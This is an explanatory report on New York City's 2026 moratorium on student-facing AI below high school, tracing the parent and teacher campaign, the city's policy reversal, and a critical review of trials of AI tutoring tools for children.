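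Nearly all of this concerned staff. Student use got a yellow light, meaning teachers should be cautious in deciding how and when to allow it (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). The guidance did not cover AI in homework or distinguish between a kindergartner and a high school senior, so parents could not tell from it whether their seven-year-old would be using a chatbot.

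The coalition rejected the guidance the same day, citing the city's admission that nobody fully understood the long-term effects of AI on how children learn (AI Moratorium Coalition, 2026). Katie Anskat, a high school teacher, objected that the department would choose the tools while teachers took the blame when something went wrong. Clancy complained that officials had quoted the Brookings report but left out its main conclusion.

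Clancy's complaint bears on how much research influenced officials. If she was right, they already had the Brookings report when they wrote the permissive guidance. They later recommended the same report to families on the web page that explains the moratorium.

Campaigners also said that parents had no say in the draft, which is partly disputed. In the city's announcement, two members of a privacy working group that includes parents praised the process, and one, Thomas Sheppard, said the district had "partnered with parents and communities". Haimson, who belonged to both the privacy group and the AI working group, said officials had repeatedly promised to let her comment before publication but never did.

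### How the opposition grew

The city gave the public 45 days to comment, until 8 May. Clancy thought the survey was just for show but saw a chance to organize. The day after the release, in *The City's AI Guidance Throws Kids to the Wolves* (Clancy, 2026), she asked readers to collect signatures and to press their Community Education Councils for resolutions. Parents for AI Caution had already posted model resolutions online.

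On 16 April the coalition rallied at City Hall. An eight-year-old named Alma asked why the mayor, who had said he didn't use AI, wanted her and her friends to use it. The protesters gave Ailish Brady, an education adviser at City Hall, their petition and Fairplay's call for a five-year national pause. In September, Brady stood beside the mayor and explained the moratorium's details to reporters.

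Petition totals in news reports range from 1,500 to more than 4,000, mostly because the reports date from different months. Bamberger's *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani* gives a higher figure for the April rally than the organizers did, possibly because the organizers based their announcement on an earlier count. The May figure comes from Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026).

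| Date in 2026 | Signatures | Education councils with resolutions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | More than 1,500 | 5 | AI Moratorium Coalition |
| 25 March | More than 1,600 | Not given | Clancy |
| 16 April | Nearly 2,000 | 5 | Class Size Matters |
| 16 April | More than 2,200 | Not given | Bamberger |
| 27 May | More than 3,000 | Not given | Chalkbeat |
| Late June | More than 4,000 | 7 | City & State |

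Four thousand signatures is not many in a system of about 900,000 students, and seven of the 32 councils is a minority. The official consultation drew more than 6,000 comments, 48% from educators and 42% from parents, according to Chalkbeat. The city had not published the results by late June, so it is unclear how many commenters wanted a moratorium. But the split suggests that educators were at least as engaged as parents, which most accounts of a "parent movement" leave out.

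Bamberger noted that some parents and teachers welcomed the guidance because they were enthusiastic about AI or thought it was already in classrooms. Opponents were better organized and came to the meetings.

### The AI high school and the seven-hour meeting

The city had also planned to open an AI-focused high school in Lower Manhattan that fall. Next Generation Technology High School would have started with about 100 ninth graders and grown to about 450 students. Parents were divided over it. On 11 March the Citywide Council on High Schools, another parent body, voted 7–3 to support the school, according to the dissenting members' *Stop the Steamrolling!* (CCHS Minority Reports, 2026). Samuels said a significant number of students had applied.

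Samuels withdrew the proposal on 27 April, two days before the Panel for Educational Policy was to vote on it. The panel has 22 voting members and approves the school system's contracts and new schools. Its chair, Gregory Faulkner, doubted that any member would have voted yes, according to The Star's *AI high school is put on hold after parental backlash* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. Faulkner objected to the school's selective admissions, a practice critics blame for segregation in the city's schools, so AI was not the only reason the proposal failed. Samuels also withdrew a disputed plan to close and move schools on the Upper West Side that day, so he seems to have been backing away from fights with parents generally.

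More than 100 people testified at the panel's meeting on 29 April, although the agenda had little to do with AI. The meeting lasted nearly seven hours and ended at 12:45 in the morning. Chalkbeat's *The AI rebellion grows in NYC* quotes a mother from Park Slope, who came with two toddlers and said she had never been an activist before. She complained that the city called AI inevitable but would not tell her which applications her children used. Julia Nasef, a student member of the panel, said many of her classmates found AI helpful for understanding mathematics and science when they used it intentionally. She asked for clear guidelines.

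The panel approved two of the three educational technology contracts before it, including one with Kaplan, a test-preparation company that had recently suffered a large data breach. It rejected the third, for Age of Learning, a program for children from preschool to second grade. According to its description, that contract included no AI products, apart from an optional feature that could use AI to recommend activities. NYC Public School Parents' *Last night at the PEP, we defeated another AI product* (2026) still counted the vote as a win against AI. The post also reports that Debra Altman, a panel member from Staten Island, thought screen time was the bigger problem and urged the panel to copy the resolution Los Angeles had passed eight days earlier.

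Another member, Naveed Hasan, had supported the AI high school but backed a two-year moratorium at the meeting, saying the city needed time to deal with privacy and learning. Faulkner, who heads the body that votes on the city's AI contracts, was less sure. "We have not had any briefings on AI research," he told Chalkbeat, adding that he was concerned about a moratorium but did not know enough about the technology.

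### The council's letter and the software freeze

On 9 June, 29 of the 51 members of the City Council asked Mamdani and Samuels to pause generative AI in schools immediately. Avilés drafted the letter with education advocates, according to Bamberger's *Slow down AI rollout in NYC public schools*, and its signers ranged from democratic socialists to a Republican. Avilés and Clancy later described it as support for a two-year moratorium. The New York City Council's *AI Moratorium Sign On Letter* (2026) mentions the two-year petition but sets no fixed term for the pause, which would last until the city has developed "rigorous guardrails".

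The letter relied on the campaigners' evidence, citing the petition, Fairplay's letter, the Brookings report and the comptroller's audit, but no experiment on learning. One signer was Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the council's technology committee. In March she had welcomed the city's guidance and looked forward to working with officials on "a workable future for technology in our schools".

At a council hearing on 24 June, education officials struggled to say how many schools used AI products, or which ones. Individual schools buy most of their own software, and the department does not always track the purchases. Officials may therefore not have had a complete list when they earlier refused to give one to Haimson's group. They later sent schools a survey.

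Samuels then emailed principals on Monday 6 July, after classes had ended, telling them to stop buying software until the new policy was ready. Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026) gives this date and was published two days after the email. Chalkbeat's late-August newsletter, *New year no software for NYC schools*, also puts the order about a month and a half earlier. Gould's report for Gothamist can be read as placing the order before the summer break, which is too early.

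The freeze exempted software that schools needed in order to open or to provide legally required services. Principals still complained, because many programs need a new purchase order every year. One Manhattan principal told Chalkbeat that the school had already set its budget and planned its extra help for struggling students around software it might not get.

### Why the administration changed course

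At Bank Street College of Education on 26 May, Samuels said of the March guidance, "We missed the mark." He said his team's attitude had been that AI was here and schools needed to figure it out. He had thought parents were afraid of AI, but came to see that they were angry and distrusted institutions, the city's data security and the companies. Clancy had made the same point in February, in Parents for AI Caution's *4 Things Making Me Mad About (Not Afraid of) AI*, after hearing Samuels call parents "anxious" at town halls. The coalition met with Samuels and his staff twice, according to MORE-UFT, but by summer it had not met with the mayor.

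At that point Samuels was thinking mainly about children aged three to five, but the final moratorium runs through eighth grade. In the weeks between, Randi Weingarten, who leads the national teachers' union, called for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools, and the council sent its letter. The grade limit rose as the pressure grew, but officials have not explained publicly how they chose eighth grade.

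Mamdani made the change sound smoother when he announced the policy on 2 September. A reporter asked how the city had got from the March guidance to a moratorium. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's transcript, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), he answered that the city had meant the guidance as "the beginning of a conversation" and had since heard from parents, students and educators. Officials had indeed always planned a second version, but nothing they said in March suggested that it would take AI away from 600,000 children.

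Council members credited the campaign. "You signed petitions. You filled our inboxes. Government listened," said Rita Joseph. Lincoln Restler thanked the mayor and chancellor for listening to students, parents, teachers and administrators. Joseph and Restler had both signed the June letter, so they were partly crediting their own efforts, but their account fits what Samuels had said in May.

Restler also made the most specific criticism of the day. He said he had received dozens of angry complaints the previous year from parents whose children were being taught to read by speaking to AI software. According to him, the school's parents, teachers and principal had not wanted the software, but a small faction in the education department was pushing it. He did not name the product, but it may well have been Amira, which listens to children read aloud and which the petition had singled out. His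 account suggests that some of the anger arose because families and staff could not refuse the software, but it does not show whether the children were learning to read.

Chancellor Samuels said that no app could replace the productive struggle of a first grader sounding out a word, and that children should not be "outsourcing it to a machine". Mayor Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits younger students, except those that companies had paid for. Neither named a study that had changed his mind. State Senator Jabari Brisport was glad the city was "not waiting a decade again", as he thought it had with smartphones. The petition closed with the same argument.

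Public opposition best explains the reversal. Most of the research the campaigners cited was available before the March guidance came out, and Clancy's complaint suggests that officials had already read some of it. Between March and September, officials learned how many people objected and how little those people trusted them. Research still helped the campaign, since the council's letter would have had much less substance without Brookings. The city's poor records probably mattered too. A department that doesn't know which AI products its schools use can't easily approve the good ones, so suspending them all is simpler.

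### One year, and only through eighth grade

When a reporter asked why the city had chosen one year instead of two, Mamdani said the city wanted time to evaluate the results and would extend or amend the policy depending on what it found. That explains why the policy has a review date, but not why the review comes after one year. David Monahan of Fairplay argued that a two-year pause would produce "the most democratic and durable policy". Two years would also have given the city time to run and analyze a proper trial. A shorter term makes it easier for the mayor to change his mind, for instance if the moratorium proves unpopular.

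Mamdani compared using AI in high school to working in a kitchen. A six-year-old is too young to slice an onion or use a stove safely, he said, but a 16-year-old is mature enough to learn. He added that teenagers already live in a world full of AI and that it would be irresponsible not to prepare them for it. Samuels likewise said high school students were about to enter a workforce that uses AI.

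The argument is reasonable, but it does not match the research well, since the clearest experimental evidence of harm comes from high school students. Guided tools and teacher supervision reduce that risk in the pilots. The city's stricter treatment of younger children is based more on a view of what is right for their age, and on caution where there is little evidence, than on any finding that AI harms them more.

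Samuels said on 2 September that "our guidance to teachers hasn't changed" since March. The city therefore kept most of the document that had caused the uproar and replaced the thin section on students.

The coalition had asked for a pause that was twice as long and covered every grade, but its members were mostly pleased. Kyle DeAngelis, a third-grade teacher in Harlem who belongs to MORE-UFT, told Mills Rodrigo that they were "overall very pleased" and that the speed of the movement had surprised him. Monahan was less enthusiastic, calling the policy "a step in the right direction" that "raises serious concerns" in Fortune's *Mamdani to New York City kids no AI until high school* (2026). He said it was not too late to adopt the two-year pause.

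The coalition objected to the high school pilots, the light restrictions on staff and the lack of measures to judge the tools by. The last objection is the strongest, because the city can't learn much from a year of pilots without deciding in advance what would count as success. Meijer wanted stricter rules for high school students, citing teenagers' mental health and their use of chatbots as therapists. Her worry is serious, but the city has banned companion chatbots in every grade, and Mamdani said that none of the pilot programs is a chatbot. Most of the use she fears happens on teenagers' own phones.

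Others want the next policy to be looser. Julie Samuels, head of the industry group Tech:NYC, was encouraged that high school students would have access to AI tools, but recommended expanding that access beyond an hour a week. She also said that strong guardrails should make safe, age-appropriate learning possible even in the younger grades. She will serve on the panel that advises the city on what to do after the year ends, according to the NYC Mayor's Office.

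## The evidence on AI for children below high school

At the September announcement, Mayor Mamdani said he had "yet to see a study showing that AI is beneficial" for elementary and middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. The kind of study he said he had not seen would have to cover children in eighth grade or below, find a benefit from AI, and not depend on funding from such companies.

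Later in the same press conference, according to the NYC Mayor's Office transcript, Mamdani said more cautiously that companies "so often" sponsor the favorable studies on generative AI for the youngest students.

### The Stanford reviews

Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, which studies how to spread effective teaching programs, published three reviews of this research in 2026. Susanna Loeb, an education researcher there, is an author of all three. The best known, *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), came out in August, a few weeks before the mayor spoke. The National Student Support Accelerator wrote it with Stanford's AI Hub for Education. Chris Agnew, who co-wrote it, told Education Week (2026) that schools short of money might turn to AI tutoring to cut costs, and that the team wanted to give their leaders something practical.

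The review draws on research about human tutoring, newer studies of AI, and interviews with tutoring companies, developers and researchers. Employees of several vendors contributed through interviews, comments or shared material. The review does not pool results or set out rules for choosing studies, so it is better read as informed advice than as a systematic review.

The paper sorts tutoring by how much contact the student has with a person. It rates human tutoring as highly effective and suggests that human tutors who get help from AI behind the scenes might do as well or better. It finds only early evidence on AI that teaches while a person supervises, and lists AI working alone as having "unknown effectiveness". The favorable judgment on AI-assisted human tutors relies heavily on one study, the Tutor CoPilot trial, which Loeb also co-wrote.

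The review's most quoted figure, that 40% to 47% of students never used an AI platform, comes from *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026). Accelerate, a nonprofit, funded the paper's two trials, which included 355 children. One took place after school with grades 1 to 5, and the other during the school day with grades 1 to 3. Every child had access to an AI reading program. The researchers randomly chose some to use it with a human tutor, who encouraged them but did not teach reading.

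The 40% and 47% figures are for the children who worked without a tutor. Their schedules included time for the program, but they used it for an average of about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other. The provider recommended at least 30. Having a tutor added one minute a week in the first district and four in the second. Reading scores did not improve.

The trials tested the effect of adding a person to the AI program. Both groups had the program, so the trials did not compare AI with anything else, although commentators have treated the outcome as a poor result for AI tutoring. Robinson told Chalkbeat, in *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out."

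Low use also occurs with learning software that doesn't use AI. The Stanford review cites a study of a mathematics platform in which 41% of 181,000 students never logged on and only 5% reached the recommended 30 minutes a week. In the reading trials, the children who used the program tended to be the stronger students, so a school that provides an AI tutor without making sure students use it may widen the gaps between stronger and weaker students that it wants to close.

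The other two Stanford reviews were more systematic. For both, software screened a large collection of papers, and researchers then checked the remaining ones against standards based on those of the What Works Clearinghouse, a federal program that rates education research. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, March 2026) found that only 20 of 818 papers gave strong evidence of cause and effect. None of the 20 tested student-facing AI in an American school. If the mayor's remark was based on this review, it was a fair summary.

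By November the count had risen to 52 papers, according to an update by Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026). Five of the new papers tested student-facing AI in American schools, but none covered only elementary schoolers. Three covered only middle schoolers, one covered high schoolers, and one covered students from fifth grade to college.

### AI that helps a human tutor

Tutor CoPilot suggests replies to a tutor who is teaching mathematics by text chat. When the tutor clicks a button, GPT-4 drafts several responses to the student's mistake, which the tutor can use, edit or ignore. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested the tool in a southern US district in the spring of 2024. Their trial included 783 tutors and 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6, and they gave the tool to about half of the tutors, chosen at random.

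Each lesson ended with a short test called an exit ticket. Students passed it in 66% of sessions when their tutor had the tool and 62% when the tutor did not. Among the tutors the company had rated lowest, the pass rate rose from 56% to 65%. Tutors with the tool more often asked students to explain their thinking and less often gave generic praise.

The gain is believable, and the tool costs only about $20 per tutor a year. But the study found no significant improvement in year-end test scores, and the researchers' rough estimate for a full year of use is 0.024 SD, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 51st. No child in the trial used AI directly, so it is evidence for a kind of AI that New York's moratorium on student-facing tools did not target.

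In the Eedi trial, AI wrote to the students, but a person read every message first. Eedi, a British company with a mathematics platform, ran the trial with Google, which supplied LearnLM, a model adapted for teaching. They published the study as *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025). The trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools, so only the younger ones were of American middle school age.

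When students got a question wrong, they received either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats a human tutor worked alone, and in others LearnLM drafted the messages for a human tutor to approve. Students helped by LearnLM answered the first question of the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those helped by a human tutor alone and 56.2% for those given a hint.

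The advantage over human tutors could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The evidence for an advantage over written hints is much stronger. Tutors approved about three-quarters of the AI's messages with little or no change, and a later check found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. Tutors most often edited messages to fix the pacing, because LearnLM kept asking questions after students had lost patience. One tutor described children who knew the answer and just wanted to go. Without a tutor editing the messages, some of those children might have closed the chat.

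### Mathematics lessons in Ghana and Sierra Leone

Rori is a mathematics tutor that works over WhatsApp on a cheap phone. In *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024) tested it in 11 schools run by Rising Academies, the network that created Rori. Five randomly chosen schools used the tutor for two half-hour sessions a week. Over about seven months, students in grades 3 to 8 at those schools gained 5.1 points on a 35-question test, compared with 2.1 points at the other six. The researchers reported an effect size of 0.36 SD, about the same as the mathematics gain from Mindspark, the practice program in Delhi.

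That figure is probably too high. Rori's users practiced during study hall, which gave them an extra hour of mathematics a week on top of their normal lessons. A quarter of the students missed the final test, about 30% in the Rori schools and 20% in the others. Those students had started with lower scores. If they would also have improved less, their absence made Rori's measured effect larger.

The result is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers assigned whole schools but analyzed the data as though they had assigned 477 children individually. If differences between schools accounted for just a tenth of the variation in progress, the margin of error would more than double, and the result would fall slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

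Rori is also only partly generative. Students work through more than 500 short lessons with explanations, practice questions, hints and worked solutions. The program uses language models to help interpret what students type and to chat with them about their goals. As with Mindspark, much of the benefit may come from practice at the right level.

The trial in Sierra Leone is a better test of generative AI. According to Walker and colleagues, Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI ran the randomized trial with 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8. For eight weeks, teachers used Gemini's guided learning mode in half their mathematics lessons. Students worked in pairs toward goals the teacher had set, then discussed the work as a class. Their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than those of students with ordinary lessons, and the stronger students gained the most.

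This is the most impressive result for AI with children of this age, but it is the kind the mayor set aside, since Google makes Gemini. It would be worth repeating with outside researchers. Even if it held up, a tool that improves on ordinary lessons in Sierra Leone might not do so in New York, where schools are very different.

### Two independent trials in Tennessee

The study that bears most directly on the mayor's claim is *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), published in August 2026. It followed the use of Khanmigo for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County. Khanmigo is the AI tutor attached to Khan Academy, a nonprofit's library of lessons and exercises. It withholds answers and asks guiding questions. A private foundation, two Canadian research councils and J-PAL funded the study, and Oreopoulos and Low registered the trial publicly. Khan Academy supplied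 records of students' activity, but the main results come from the district's own mathematics tests.

Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two grades. Struggling students in those grades used Khan Academy with Khanmigo during their daily remedial session, while those in the other grades kept the usual mix of teaching, worksheets and, in most schools, other software. Over a school year, the Khanmigo group gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more than the other group. For students who took part for the whole second year, the estimated extra gain is 0.14 standard deviations, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to between the 55th and 56th.

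An independent trial found that a program with generative AI helped middle schoolers, but it is unclear whether the AI caused the improvement. Earlier estimates for Khan Academy without an AI tutor imply a similar gain for each hour of practice. Nearly all students tried Khanmigo, the AI tutor, but in the second year the typical student sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practiced. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open by default, but use did not noticeably change.

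"The issue is that most students don't use it that way," Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, meaning as a good tutor. Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the trial. EdWorkingPapers, which published the draft, lists coverage that includes a review in which Khan Academy founder Sal Khan highlighted the 0.14 figure, and a news article described as reporting "no learning gains". The article is wrong because the program did produce learning gains, though it may turn out that the AI didn't contribute to them.

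A companion experiment in the same district tried to separate the two. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle schoolers to practice on a program called NUMI with or without its AI tutor. They also randomly chose which students had to answer three questions in a row correctly after a mistake before moving on. FutureEd reported that students used the software, which researchers had built, for one 50-minute class and took the test a week later.

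Students with the AI tutor worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but got more of them right. A week later they had not learned significantly more overall. Walker and colleagues found that among students who had to get three correct answers in a row, AI improved performance on one item they had practiced but not on the broader measure. The result is small and comes from a single lesson, but this is the best-controlled comparison available for American children because the software was otherwise the same for both groups.

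### Amira and Coursemojo

Amira, the reading program New York parents objected to most, is widely used despite limited evidence that it works. Iowa put $3 million into a yearlong project with it in 2024, K-12 Dive reported. None of the 52 papers in the Stanford reviews evaluates it. Loeb told a reporter for *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* that there was no "solid research showing that AI tutoring can work in the U.S. at scale". A mother quoted in the same article thought Amira "got hung up on all the wrong things", and her son refused to use it. Her account illustrates the engagement problem but can't show whether other children learn to read with the program.

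Amira also shows the problem with grouping different tools under the label "AI". Its main function is to detect mistakes as a child reads aloud, which speech recognition can do without generating text. A good trial of that feature would be weak evidence about chatbots, whatever the result. It is also hard to see how much of a program built around that feature will be left once the city turns off its AI.

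The evidence is stronger for Coursemojo, which questions sixth graders about their reading and comments on their writing. Walker and colleagues list two studies that compared its users with similar students who had ordinary English lessons. In the first, users scored about 8 points higher on the state test. In the second, they scored 10.5 points higher on the state test but no better on a different standardized test. Neither study was a randomized trial, and the Stanford summary does not identify the funders.

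The table lists the trials and comparisons. "Independent" means that the company or organization behind the product neither funded the study nor analyzed its data.

| Tool | Children | Design | Result | Generative AI | Funding and analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor CoPilot | 1,013 in grades 3–6, US | Tutors randomized, about 7 weeks | Exit ticket passes up 4 points; no significant year-end gain | Yes, used only by tutors | University team; one lead author worked part-time for the tutoring company; paper names no funder |
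| Eedi and LearnLM | 165 aged 13–15, UK | Students and chats randomized | 5.5 points above human tutors, possibly chance; 10 points above hints | Yes, with a person checking | Google and Eedi |
| Rori | 477 in grades 3–8, Ghana | 11 schools randomized, about 7 months | 0.36 SD, probably too high | Partly | One author at the developer; paper names no outside funder |
| Gemini guided learning | 1,423 in grades 7–8, Sierra Leone | Randomized, 8 weeks | 0.258 SD | Yes | Google and Fab AI |
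| AI reading program | 355 in grades 1–5, US | Human helper randomized; all had the AI | No reading gain from the helper | Unclear | Independent |
| Khanmigo with Khan Academy | Grades 6–8 in 18 schools, US | Grades randomized, 2 years | 0.06–0.08 SD a year for the whole program | Yes, but rarely used | Independent |
| NUMI | More than 6,000 in grades 6–8, US | Same software with or without AI, one class | No significant overall gain a week later | Yes | University researchers, who built the software |
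| Coursemojo | 4,816 in grade 6, US | Two comparisons, not randomized | 8 and 10.5 points on state tests | Yes | Not given in the Stanford summary |

### How company money can bias a study

A company can usually get a flattering result without falsifying anything. It can choose an easy comparison, such as one in which its users get extra time on the subject, or test students with questions that resemble its own exercises. It can also report only on students who used the product as recommended. On the mathematics platform with 181,000 students, only the most committed 5% did, and they would probably have done well anyway.

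Companies can also choose which studies to publish. If a firm ran five trials of a product that does nothing, each with 100 students per group, the best result would show a gain of about 0.16 SD on average, purely by chance. Publishing only that trial would mislead readers, even if the trial itself was run properly.

Registration makes selective reporting harder because researchers publicly state, before they analyze the data, what they will measure and which result counts most. *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* (2026), for example, committed to comparing each student's results on the topic they had practiced with their results on one they had not. Outsiders can then notice if a registered trial is never published, or is published with a different main result.

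In the Tutor CoPilot study, for example, Wang and colleagues had registered year-end mathematics scores as their main outcome. But students switched between tutors with and without the tool, which blurred the comparison, so the researchers reported exit tickets instead. The change was sensible and they explained it openly. However, the new measure was also the one with a significant gain, and one of the two lead authors had worked for the tutoring company to build the tool into its platform. Because the original outcome was registered, readers can see the change and give the four-point gain somewhat less weight.

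The Khanmigo trial's results are also incomplete. Oreopoulos and Low registered Tennessee's annual state test as a second main outcome but had not added those results as of August. Because they registered the test, they can't easily leave out its results if they are weaker than those from the district's tests.

Registering a trial doesn't prevent a badly chosen comparison, so it also helps to have outside researchers design the trial, hold the data and keep the right to publish. They may still need the company's cooperation, as Oreopoulos and Low did for Khanmigo's chat records. Outside researchers also have their own interests. Academics like striking results as much as anyone, and the NUMI researchers were testing software that researchers had built.

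Company funding is therefore a reason to read a study more closely, not to dismiss it. Google and Eedi reported that their AI's lead over human tutors might be zero, although the paper's abstract gives the 5.5-point lead without that warning. A city that ignored every company-funded study would also miss those with unfavorable results.

### Whether the mayor was right

If Mamdani meant that no independent study shows a benefit, he was wrong. A few weeks earlier, the Khanmigo trial had reported a benefit for middle schoolers in a program that included generative AI. Tutor CoPilot is a second, partial exception, if one counts AI that only the tutor sees.

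Mamdani's claim is much harder to dispute if he meant that no independent study has shown that the AI itself improves learning. The gains in Tennessee may have come entirely from extra practice, and the NUMI experiment, which isolated the effect of the AI, found at most a small improvement on one item. He could have defended the narrower claim that nobody without a stake in the product has shown that children learn more over a school year from generative AI than from the same lessons without it.

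None of these trials, regardless of who funded them, compared children below third grade who used student-facing AI with children who did not. The moratorium starts with two-year-olds, so about half of the grades it covers have no such trial.

### Missing evidence, evidence of no effect and evidence of harm

Showing that a tool doesn't work takes a large trial with a result close to zero and a narrow margin of error, like the one on laptops in Peru. Generative AI has no such trial with children, yet people on both sides tend to treat "no study shows that it works" as if it meant "studies show that it doesn't". The NUMI trial comes closest, but it covered one class period, which is too little to judge a tool that children might use all year. In the two reading trials, hardly anyone used the software enough for it to help or hurt. The Stanford reviews offer no evidence for or against Amira.

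There is also little evidence of harm below high school. The Chinese homework study covered students from seventh grade up, and the study of ALEKS, a mathematics practice program, covered students from fifth grade up. Walker and colleagues attribute the drop in study time in the ALEKS data to the older students. Both studies concern students who could get answers from a chatbot on their own, so schools can learn little from them about a tutor that gives hints in class. None of the trials in the table found that student-facing AI significantly lowered children's scores.

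The clearest sign of harm comes from teachers' use of AI. Walker and colleagues report on Alp Sungu's experiment in Turkey with grades 5 to 12. Students whose teachers received a chatbot for a semester became less motivated and less confident, though nobody had told them about the AI. Average exam scores did not change, but scores fell among students of weaker teachers.

Together, the trials suggest that most children in New York will lose little measurable learning from a year without these tools, but give little reason to think that using them in supervised lessons harms children.

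Few studies last a full year or more. The Khanmigo trial is the longest, but it measured gains within each term, while students still had access to the program. Its effects were larger in the second year, when students practiced more, which is mildly encouraging. In their November update, Walker and colleagues concluded that the research still does not show whether AI can produce lasting gains. No one has followed children who started with AI in the early grades to see how well they later read, write or persist with a hard problem.

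More trials are planned. Eedi's *Launched* describes a second study with Google DeepMind, which will include 1,525 students in years 8 to 10 but last only 12 weeks. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* outlines a much larger test of Rori in Ghana. New York could run its own trial in middle schools, where the evidence is most promising but still unsettled.

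## The dispute after the announcements, September to December 2026

Critics attacked the limits as soon as the cities announced them. Some of the parents who had campaigned for New York's moratorium thought it too weak, while other people feared that it would deprive children of useful help. By December much of the argument was about what the rules covered in practice. Companies were disputing New York's list of products, and Google was threatening to withdraw its search engine from schools that block AI.

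### Parents who wanted stricter limits

Kelly Clancy of Parents for AI Caution objected that, from third grade up, New York only recommends limits on screen time, which she called "easily ignored recommendations" (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*). Schools can indeed ignore them, whereas the limits in Los Angeles are binding. But no trial has shown that 30 minutes is better than 60, so a flexible figure is easier to defend than a strict one. The bigger weakness is that nobody will know whether schools followed the advice unless they record students' minutes.

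Clancy also wanted the high school pilots stopped. Gould (2026) reported in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* that she called them a "gift" to the technology industry and a way to hand teachers' work to AI. In her statement to Klein, she said students would be "guinea pigs" for companies before the city had any safeguards. The city replies that a trained teacher supervises every session. New York City Public Schools also limits each student to one pilot and promises to send guidance to families in participating classes. Trials of similar tools suggest that the students face little risk. The complaint still has some merit, because the city invited schools to apply before it had finished planning how to evaluate the pilots, and without an evaluation it would expose students to any risk there is without learning anything.

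Other campaigners welcomed the bans but also wanted limits on screen time and on YouTube in class, and they worried about data privacy, according to *Banning AI Alone Won't Snuff Out the 'TechLash,' Parent Advocates Say* (Klein, 2026). In *Across the US, School Districts Wrestle With Classroom AI Policy* (Hendrix, Mills Rodrigo and Karpas, 2026), a reporter who attended a July meeting of New York's Panel for Educational Policy described people asking for paintbrushes, pencils and books. These parents saw AI as the latest of many intrusions, so a moratorium that left laptops in classrooms was unlikely to satisfy them.

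### Children who might lose out

Jean-Claude Brizard, a former New York teacher and principal, runs Digital Promise, a nonprofit concerned with technology and equity. He told Klein that the moratorium felt like a "knee-jerk reaction". He said that children from middle- and upper-income families would learn to use AI anyway, and that poor children would suffer.

The first half of his prediction is plausible. *Protected, Not Restricted* (National Parents Union, 2026), a national poll of public school parents, found that 68% of those with the highest incomes said AI skills would be essential or very important to their child's career, compared with 38% of those with the lowest. Rich families can also buy AI teaching. Alpha School, a private school in Lower Manhattan, charges nearly $65,000 a year and teaches academic subjects with AI-driven software for two hours a day (Gioino, *Mamdani to New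 York City kids*, 2026).

It is less clear that poor children will suffer as a result, because access to technology does not reliably help. Free broadband in Chicago was associated with lower achievement among students who were already struggling, and unsupervised AI use in a Chinese county was associated with lower exam scores. Alpha claims its students rank in the top 1 or 2% nationally, but it does not have to report results to the state, and children whose parents can pay such fees would probably do well elsewhere. Young children also have time to catch up. A third grader in New York will finish high school in 2036, when schools will probably be using very different products.

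The argument is stronger for older teenagers. Seniors in Los Angeles will graduate in June after a year in which the district blocked AI on its devices, and many will go straight to colleges and jobs where people use it daily. More than 250 chief executives, including those of Microsoft and IBM, have signed a letter calling for computer science and AI education in every high school. Several of the signers sell AI. Gioino cites the letter in arguing against New York's pause, but because it concerns high schools, it conflicts much more with Los Angeles's policy.

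*NYC’s DOE AI Ban?* (2026), an analysis by the civic technology group BetaNYC, suggested teaching students about AI within New York's existing computer science program instead of in two separate lessons. It also described Norway's rules, under which schools keep AI almost entirely out of classrooms before age 13, allow supervised use from 14 to 16 and teach deliberate use from 17 to 19. New York's policy is fairly similar, although its pilots reach only a small share of older students.

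Janice Jackson, who used to run Chicago's schools, raised the needs of disabled students and those still learning English. She told Axios that technology lets teachers adapt lessons for them and that "we shouldn't throw that out". New York's exceptions address most of this concern because they cover tools the law requires and some others. They may be less help to a child who struggles to read but has no diagnosis or legal plan. Jackson did not condemn the bans and said it was too early to judge each policy.

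In *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, Jaime Casap made a harsher case on behalf of struggling readers, comparing the retreat from classroom AI to families' refusal of the measles vaccine. His example was New Mexico, which has been under a court order since 2018 to serve its most underserved students better and turned to the reading program Amira in 2025. The comparison is poor because decades of research support the vaccine, while the Stanford reviews of AI in schools found no study of Amira that met their standards. But New Mexico uses Amira to screen children for reading problems, which is different from teaching them. A school that gives up such a screener needs another way to find the children who are falling behind.

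### Complaints about how officials decided

Keri Rodrigues, president of the National Parents Union, called New York's policy "a political mess" and said parents had been promised a voice but received a finished policy. The city consulted the public in the spring about the March guidance, but not about the moratorium, which it announced eight days before classes began. In Los Angeles, even the school board had no say in the AI block.

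Rodrigues's group campaigns against bans, so she disliked the result as well as the process. But people who liked the result also complained about the process. Members of the AIM Coalition told Mills Rodrigo that they hoped for a more democratic process after this year. One parent said the only notice of the March guidance had been a sheet of paper in a child's backpack.

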